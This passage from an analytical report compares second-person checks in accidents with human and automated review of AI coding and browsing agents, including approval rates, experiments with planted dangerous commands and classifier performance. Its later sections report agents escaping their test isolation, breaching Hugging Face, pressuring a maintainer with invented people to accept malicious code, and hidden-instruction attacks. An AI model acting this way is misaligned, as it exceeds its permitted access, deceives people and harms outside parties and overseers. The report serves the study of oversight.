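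According to Modern Railways, the signallers had no indication that anything was wrong. A colleague asked to check the same screen would have read the same false information.

*Loss of speed restrictions on the Cambrian line* (2018), a report by RAIB, the British agency that investigates rail accidents, records that the driver mentioned to the signaller the next morning that the speeds on the cab display did not take account of the temporary restrictions. The restrictions had been in place for a long time, so a driver who knew the line had another source of information and could notice that they were missing. The driver would have been much less likely to notice a missing new restriction, because he or she might never have heard of it.

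Four trains ran without the restrictions that morning. RAIB's *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019) found that one approached a level crossing at 80 km/h where the limit was 30 km/h. At that speed, a person would have had only 7.5 seconds to cross after first seeing the train, instead of the 20 they should have had. The driver's report ended the dangerous situation, but avoiding an accident also took luck.

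### Comparing the cases

| Case | State of the bypass | What the second person had to go on | How someone found the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanderbilt, 2017 | The nurse knew, but no reviewer was assigned | No one was asked to check | A colleague read the vial after the patient's heart had stopped |
| Sterigenics, 2004 | Announced | The same mistaken belief as the technicians, and no gas reading | Gas alarms sounded just before the explosion |
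| Citigroup, 2024 | Announced or unannounced | Not reported | A third employee noticed the account balances 90 minutes after posting |
| Cambrian lines, 2017 | Silent | A signalling screen that wrongly showed the data as loaded | A driver noticed the cab display the next morning |

Sterigenics is the only clear example of a bypass announced to a second person, and the announcement did not help. The technicians told their supervisor which step was missing, and a message that specific should help a reviewer. But he also needed to know what the step was for, and the technicians could not tell him because they had misunderstood it too. The computer could have displayed the danger when it asked for the password. This case shows that an announced bypass can fail in this way, but one case can't show how often that happens.

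At Vanderbilt, a rule requiring a second check would have needed to specify what the colleague should check. Comparing the vial with the order should have revealed the error, but checking only the order or the writing on the bag would have missed it. The Citigroup case does not show whether telling a reviewer about a bypass helps, because what the official was told is unknown.

The Cambrian failure resembles Three Mile Island, where the pumps were running but closed valves blocked the water. In both cases, someone who checked the wrong thing would have been reassured. A signaller could have found the missing restrictions by asking a driver what the cab display showed, but would have had no reason to ask unless a routine procedure required it.

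At Vanderbilt, at Citigroup and on the Cambrian lines, the person who found the failure used information that had not misled the first person. This fits the earlier argument that a separate source of information makes two people's errors less dependent. None of the three who found the failures was an assigned checker, but this is weak evidence against assigned checks, because if an assigned checker had caught any of these errors at once, there would probably have been no accident and no report.

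### Why these cases cannot give a detection rate

Calculating a detection rate requires counting both the errors that reviewers caught and those they missed. Accident reports contain mostly misses, because a successful check usually leaves nothing to investigate. For example, if a nurse's colleague had read the label on the vecuronium vial in time, the nurse would have put it back and fetched the Versed.

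An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose 1,000 errors reach a second person during bypasses, and investigators write reports on one in 10 of the errors that person misses but only one in 1,000 of those they catch.

| True detection rate | Misses with a report | Catches with a report | Detection rate calculated from the reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70 | 0.3 | 0.4% |
| 70% | 30 | 0.7 | 2.3% |
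| 95% | 5 | 0.95 | 16% |

Judging by the reports, even a reviewer who catches 95% of errors would seem to miss most of them. Researchers could correct the figures if they knew what share of catches and what share of misses are reported, but nobody seems to know either share for checks made during a bypass.

Citigroup's figures have a similar gap. The bank recorded ten near misses of at least $1 billion in 2024 and 13 the year before, according to an internal report that Gandel and Franklin saw. They define a near miss as processing the wrong amount but recovering the money. That definition excludes errors that the second official catches before the bank processes the payment, so the count leaves out the second check's best results. Banks do not have to report near misses to regulators, so there are no comprehensive public figures.

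Even a fatal error may not reach the authorities promptly. The inspectors say Vanderbilt should have reported the death to the state health department. It did not, and they investigated only after receiving a complaint. A court later convicted the nurse, and AORN (2022), an association of operating-room nurses, asked how many nurses would now risk reporting their own mistakes. If fewer do, researchers will have an even less complete record of what happens after an override.

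Investigators also know how the event ended and that the vial contained vecuronium, so the warning on its top seems impossible to miss. The nurse had turned the vial over to read the mixing instructions and never checked the name. To find out how often a reasonable colleague would notice, researchers would have to give the same vial and bag to nurses who don't know that anything is wrong.

Hindsight also makes explanations easy to find. A banking specialist told Lake that the Citigroup error might indicate gaps in training, poorly set alerts or complacency. Any of these is possible, but they could explain almost any error that two people missed. CSB's account of the shared belief at Sterigenics is more convincing because its investigators asked other employees what they thought the gas washes were for. But those interviews also took place after the explosion, when everyone knew that skipping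 the washes was dangerous.

Even basic facts can be uncertain. The main text of CSB's report puts the explosion shortly after 2 p.m., but its timeline gives 3:11, and CSB's web page *Sterigenics Ethylene Oxide Explosion* gives about 3 p.m. The report also states that the fire department arrived at 2:47, so the earliest time is the most plausible. At Vanderbilt, inspectors interviewed the nurse more than ten months after the death, and she could not say with certainty how much of the drug she had given. It is harder still to establish what a second person saw or assumed in a brief exchange.

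A bank could estimate the detection rate from its own records by counting the wrong payments that second officials reject and the errors that staff find after approval, separately for the normal system and for backup screens. If officials rejected 70 wrong payments entered on a backup screen and staff later found another 30, the apparent detection rate would be 70%. The true rate would be lower if some errors remained undiscovered, but comparing the two systems' rates could still show whether officials catch a smaller share of errors when the normal system is out of use.

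## How human reviewers of AI agents perform

People check AI agents at two points. In approval, the agent stops before an action and waits for a person to allow it. In later review, a person examines what the agent has already produced, such as code, an answer or a log of its steps. Approval can prevent an irreversible action, but the person has to judge the action before seeing its effects. A later reviewer has more to look at, and can still prevent harm if nobody has used the work yet.

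In most studies of AI agents, one person checks the agent's work and nobody checks that person. The agent is like a nurse who draws up a dose, and the reviewer is like the colleague who checks it. These studies measure how many of the agent's errors one reviewer catches, but not what a second reviewer would add.

### What approval rates show

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users by default for permission before running a command or changing a file. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who see many of these requests stop paying close attention to them. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents.

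Most requests are harmless, and a perfect reviewer would approve all of those, so the 97% approval rate does not show that users are bad at spotting dangerous requests. If an agent made 10,000 requests and 10 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve the other 9,990, or 99.9%.

| Reviewer | Dangerous requests rejected, of 10 | Harmless requests rejected, of 9,990 | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
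| Perfect | 10 | 0 | 99.9% |
| Careful but fussy | 10 | 290 | 97% |
| Inattentive | 1 | 299 | 97% |

The last two reviewers have the same approval rate, although one catches every dangerous request and the other misses nine out of ten. To tell them apart, researchers need to know which requests were dangerous. The figure for plans has the same limitation, since a user may reject a safe plan because she wants a different design. Still, the figure suggests that users don't approve everything by reflex.

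In a survey of 16 users for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three said they read permission requests carefully, and 13 used the "Always Allow" button just to get rid of them. Anthropic's records show a similar pattern on a larger scale. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without a request, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. Users started a quarter of interactive sessions with permission requests turned off entirely, bypassing the human check they were supposed to perform.

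A user who does read the request may not learn much from it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 incident reports and finds that the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request contained too little information. For instance, a request to run a script may show the script's name but not what it will do to the user's files, so reading the request more slowly would not help. Like the accident reports discussed earlier, this collection gives no detection rate, because it leaves out the harmful requests that users refused.

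### A dangerous command in the middle of a session

Anthropic measured detection directly in an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. The testers did coding work in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

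Anthropic gave the same commands to the classifier in its "auto mode", a program that blocks actions it classifies as too risky. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands. Anthropic also reports how often the classifier and the human reviewers disagreed, which is enough to fill in the whole table.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
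| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

This experiment is a rare case in which the same dangerous actions went to both an automated safeguard and a person. With the classifier alone, 11% of the commands would get through. With the classifier off and a person like these testers reviewing instead, 86% would get through. Using both would stop 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. However, nobody told the testers that a safeguard was missing and that they should look harder, so the experiment did not test an announced bypass.

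The testers refused only six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. If their misses had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have refused about 16. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Some commands may have looked less dangerous than others to both people and the classifier.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. This drop is consistent with people getting used to approving, as in the experiments on rare targets. But the testers who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start, which could explain part of the drop.

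The 13.6% may not apply to developers working on their own projects. The testers had nothing of their own to lose, which probably made them less careful, although knowing they were being evaluated could have made them more careful. Anthropic was also testing a product it wanted to make the default. It does not report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier refused. Users in general refuse 3% of all requests. If the testers also refused 3%, they were hardly more likely to refuse a dangerous command late in a session than any other command.

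### Reviewing code that has passed its tests

A person who reviews an agent's work later usually has the results of automated tests as well as the work itself. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when the tests pass but the code is wrong. Their 36 participants, most of them intermediate programmers, each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it visibly failed the tests, and in two it contained a defect that the tests did not detect.

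The researchers had told participants that the tests covered only basic functions. This was a general warning, like those in Skitka's experiments. It was weaker than an announced bypass because the researchers did not say which requirement was untested.

Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each participant got. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects with a result (39%).

| Stage | Hidden defects, of 71 |
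|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it by this route | 26 |
| Fixed it another way | 2 |

Few participants skipped the check, and the largest loss came from those who checked the wrong thing. In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal this, because the balance should then be zero. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not. A reviewer has to think of the refund test, but would then probably see the defect at once.

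Participants were usually confident even when they had missed something, rating their confidence four or five out of five in 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained. A manager would therefore learn little by asking reviewers whether they are sure. Time spent was a better guide. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not, though some of the extra time presumably went into the repair.

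Programming skill mattered more than familiarity with agents. The six beginners resolved 17% of the hidden defects, and the seven advanced programmers resolved 57%. Frequent users of AI agents did no better than less frequent users. An agent can write code that its user could not have written and may be unable to review.

After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had done. Participants resolved 10 of 36 hidden defects before this feedback and 18 of 35 after it. They checked about as often as before, but were better at recognising what was wrong. This fits the earlier evidence that individual feedback can improve checking, but there was no group without feedback, so practice could also explain the improvement.

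A visible failure may also have made people more alert, but only briefly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task that had failed its tests, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, so the difference may be much smaller than it looks. If the difference is real, a warning that a safeguard is off should come with the item to be checked, because a warning at the start of a shift may wear off after the first few correct items.

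The 39% is an average over defects the researchers chose, and the rate for individual tasks ranged from 8% to 75%. The experiment had no second reviewer. At these rates, a hospital-style rule requiring a colleague's signature would do little to catch the hardest defect, unless the colleague thought of a test the first person had not.

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) describes some working developers who rely on tests even more heavily. They find agents' code hard to review and treat passing tests as a guarantee that it is correct, so they would have missed all of the hidden defects in the experiment.

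### Reading an agent's log

When an agent has looked something up or filled in a form, the reviewer may have only its answer and a record of its steps. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues asked 12 employees of a large technology company to judge answers an agent had found by browsing the web. Half the answers were wrong. Participants could use the web themselves and had about five minutes for each answer.

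The reviewers saw some answers with the agent's ordinary log of actions and screenshots. They saw others with a new display that listed what the task required and what the agent had assumed, with links to the evidence.

| | Ordinary log | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 73% | 77% |
| Wrong answers caught, of 24 | 13 | 13 |
| Right answers rejected, of 24 | 2 | 0 |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

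The counts in the middle rows follow from the percentages and averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report. The new display made people slightly more accurate only because they raised fewer false alarms, not because they caught more wrong answers. It helped them find errors faster, but it also made them more confident in the wrong answers they accepted.

One reason may be that the display repeated the agent's mistakes. It was based on the agent's reasoning, so if that reasoning wrongly treated a requirement as met, the display showed a green tick beside it. In an earlier part of the same project, a participant read in the log that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart and believed it, although the cart held only two. Looking in the cart would have given the participant information that didn't come from the agent. A reviewer who works from the agent's account is doing something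 close to a primed check.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing outputs cannot reliably catch agents' errors, and that people should therefore supervise agents while the agents work. Both user studies support the first claim, but they don't establish the second, because Anthropic's testers supervised an agent while it worked and caught only 13.6% of the dangerous commands. The three detection rates are not directly comparable. Half of the answers in the browsing study were wrong, which gave people a good reason to keep looking, whereas each of Anthropic's testers faced a single dangerous command among many ordinary ones.

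### Review at a company that doubled its output

Researchers who study working companies usually cannot plant defects, so they count what happens to the code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of a software company whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to double their productivity with AI. The company counted merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change that colleagues can examine before somebody merges it into the product. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

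By the end of the period, the average active developer was producing 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but the company did not have twice as many reviewers.

| Share of pull requests | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Received a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI program | about 19% | about 84% |
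| Merged | 91% | 85% |

The number of pull requests at the company more than tripled. If the 89% figure is from the same starting period, the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. Each reviewer handled roughly twice as many pull requests as before, and most of the additional reviews were approvals without a comment. A reviewer who approves without a comment may have read the change carefully, but the approval, like a nurse's co-signature, does not show what the reviewer did.

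He et al. call the merge rate "essentially flat", although a footnote reports that it fell from 91% to 85%. The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, declined slightly. Neither number measures missed errors, so they don't show that the company lost nothing by reviewing less. A reviewer who missed every defect would merge every change. Developers revert a change only after somebody has noticed a fault, and they may fix the fault with a new change instead. If people read less of the code, they may also notice fewer of its faults.

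The growth in bug fixes may be less reassuring. The researchers estimate that, at April 2026 usage levels, fixes per developer had grown 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. They could not tell whether developers were fixing old defects or new ones. After merging a change written with AI, a developer was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the code base than to open a new feature. The researchers conclude that quality did not suddenly collapse, but acknowledge that their measures miss defects and incidents.

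Studies of open-source projects also count reviews rather than errors, and their results differ on how much AI changes review rates. In 332 active projects covered by *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), the share of merged pull requests reviewed by a person was 3 to 12 percentage points lower for those written by AI. The gap was not consistent when the data were weighted differently by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors may account for much of it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests from people working with AI were closed without an explicit review.

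When people do review AI-written code, they may spend longer on it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, which found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review with AI-written code than with human-written code. He et al. found no additional rounds at their company, although changes written with AI took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge. Extra rounds could mean that reviewers were finding more errors, or that the code was harder to understand.

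### A maintainer who refused malicious code

In July 2026, a reviewer who was not part of a study faced an agent that was trying to get malicious code accepted. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, was running cybersecurity exercises with full internet access. It had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which normally block dangerous activity, to see what the models could do. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, one agent went beyond the exercise and proposed malicious code to a real open-source project. It also invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept. The maintainer refused the code.

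AISI's staff knew that the classifiers were off. The maintainer had no reason to know, so for them the bypass was unannounced, but their check still worked. Maintainers of public projects routinely receive code from strangers, so they may be more suspicious than someone reviewing a colleague's work. The invented supporters could have made the code seem safer than it was, although their apparent agreement all came from one source.

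Selective reporting affects this case less than most accidents, because AISI reviewed all 122 runs of the exercise and would probably have found any malicious code that a maintainer had accepted. But it is still a single success, and a reviewer who catches only half of such attempts would have produced the same result half the time.

AISI's own staff took longer to notice. The unauthorised activity began on 25 July, but nobody had set up live monitoring for this exercise. Staff had no alert until the morning of 28 July, when a general security monitor flagged unusual data leaving a test system. They began reading the agent's activity within minutes and stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI concluded that in several cases the outcome had depended on "human vigilance" rather than on a reliable technical barrier.

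### Who noticed the Hugging Face breach

Earlier that month, agents in a cybersecurity test at the AI developer OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's staff knew the company had switched off some safeguards for the test, but nobody realised at first that the isolation meant to keep the agents off the internet had also failed. OpenAI's technical report, published in August, shows when its staff saw signs of trouble.

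| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | A team observed an agent using an improvised message board and instances of forbidden internet access | The report's account of events gives no immediate response |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert about agents scanning the internal network | Responders traced it to the test, and on-call staff advised that stopping the run was not required |
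| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of an internal software store, which agents had taken over | Staff took the store offline and blocked the weaknesses they knew about, and tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | Staff detected suspicious activity on internal systems | They investigated and contacted Hugging Face |
| 20 July | They concluded that the activity was probably connected with the breach | They told Hugging Face and began to contain it |

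The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, two weeks after the first alert in June. Hugging Face noticed before OpenAI did and disclosed the breach on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some exposed credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them.

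The responders on 27 June investigated the alert, correctly identified the test it came from, and found the message board, but they mistakenly judged that the test could continue. Knowing that the activity came from a test may have reassured them, because a cybersecurity test is supposed to produce suspicious behaviour. A detection rate that measures only whether somebody saw the problem would count their response as a success.

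OpenAI says that in early July its incident response leaders did not understand the significance of the message board, even though one of its teams had seen agents using it in May. More people had looked at the problem than a double-check rule would require, but they had not combined what they knew. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises the report as showing that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

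The research organisations METR and Redwood Research published a separate 91-page analysis. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, and they focused on how the agents worked together. That period starts after both alerts and ends before OpenAI noticed the breach, so the company's own account is the main source for most of what its staff saw and decided.

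### A legal requirement for two people

The EU's AI Act will require a second reviewer for one use of AI, identifying people at a distance from biometric data, for example by matching a face in a crowd to a database. Under Article 14(5), an organisation may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Organisations are especially likely to want such systems for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, but the rule does not apply to those uses where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

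The word "separately" suggests an independent double check, but the article does not say that the second reviewer must be unaware of the first's conclusion. Both reviewers also start from a match the system proposed and may compare the same two photographs, so a close likeness could mislead them both. A record of where the matched person was at the time would be a better second source than another look at the face.

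### Automated reviewers and shared blind spots

Several of these results favour having another program do the check. An automated reviewer can examine every action, and in Anthropic's experiment the classifier performed equally well however long the session lasted, while the testers got worse. Automated review may also be the only way to keep up with what agents produce. The company that He and colleagues studied moved much of its review to AI because its staff could not read everything its agents wrote. OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face breach says that guardrails from its commercial products, which were not running in the test, would have flagged the agents' behaviour as unsafe. OpenAI made that judgement after the breach, when it already knew what to look for.

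Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among sessions where users approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose which mode to work in, the comparison covers only flagged sessions, and another AI model graded the harm.

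In another evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, Trajectory Labs tried to trick agents with malicious instructions hidden in the material they were reading. None of the attacks succeeded against the three Claude models running in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with permission checks switched off, so the classifier had almost nothing left to stop.

The main objection to automated reviewers is that they may miss the same problems as the agent, because the two systems may have learned from similar data. This is the same problem of dependence that arises with a human colleague. It is most extreme when a user asks an agent to check its own code. Some of Dissanayake's participants did this, and a general request to check the code often failed to expose the defect.

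The 89% figure does not settle the objection, because the researchers chose the dangerous commands themselves. As with Grasha's planted errors, the classifier had little in common with the source of the commands. An agent's own mistakes might be harder for the classifier to recognise. The same limitation applies to tests by Apollo Research, an AI safety company that inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic improved the classifier in response to those tests, and its miss rate on the attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

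THERP's formula gives a rough idea of how much shared blind spots would matter. Suppose the classifier would miss 11% of an agent's errors if it shared no blind spots with the agent. At THERP's high level of dependence, it would miss about 56% and catch 44%, roughly three times the share that Anthropic's testers caught. It would do worse than the testers only if dependence exceeded about 85%. THERP's levels were designed for people, and two AI systems might exceed that figure. But the calculation does show that a shared weakness alone is not enough reason to prefer a tired human reviewer, who has other weaknesses.

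A developer can reduce the overlap by giving the reviewer information that the agent did not use. Anthropic's classifier now checks whether a destination for code is public or private, and whether a command would discard unsaved work. In one case inside the company, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public site instead, but the classifier blocked it. An agent focused on delivering the report could easily overlook who would be able to read it. A reviewer that looks up the destination can check this even if the agent did not consider it.

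Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Its experiment does little to support that advice, but the testers were approving a stream of mostly routine commands. A developer who stops to examine one important change is more like the Sydney nurses who chose to ask for a check. The higher rejection rate for plans also suggests that people engage more with larger decisions.

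Auto mode also hands decisions back to the user in one situation that resembles a hospital override. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, and the agent cannot make progress, Claude Code returns to asking for manual approval. The person then replaces the automated safeguard just when the agent has been attempting actions classified as dangerous. People may be much better at judging these requests than the 13.6% suggests, because the blocks give them a reason to be suspicious, but they may also be impatient to finish the task. Anthropic's experiment did not cover this case, but researchers could change it slightly to do so, by planting the dangerous command after a series of blocks and telling only half of the testers what the classifier had blocked.
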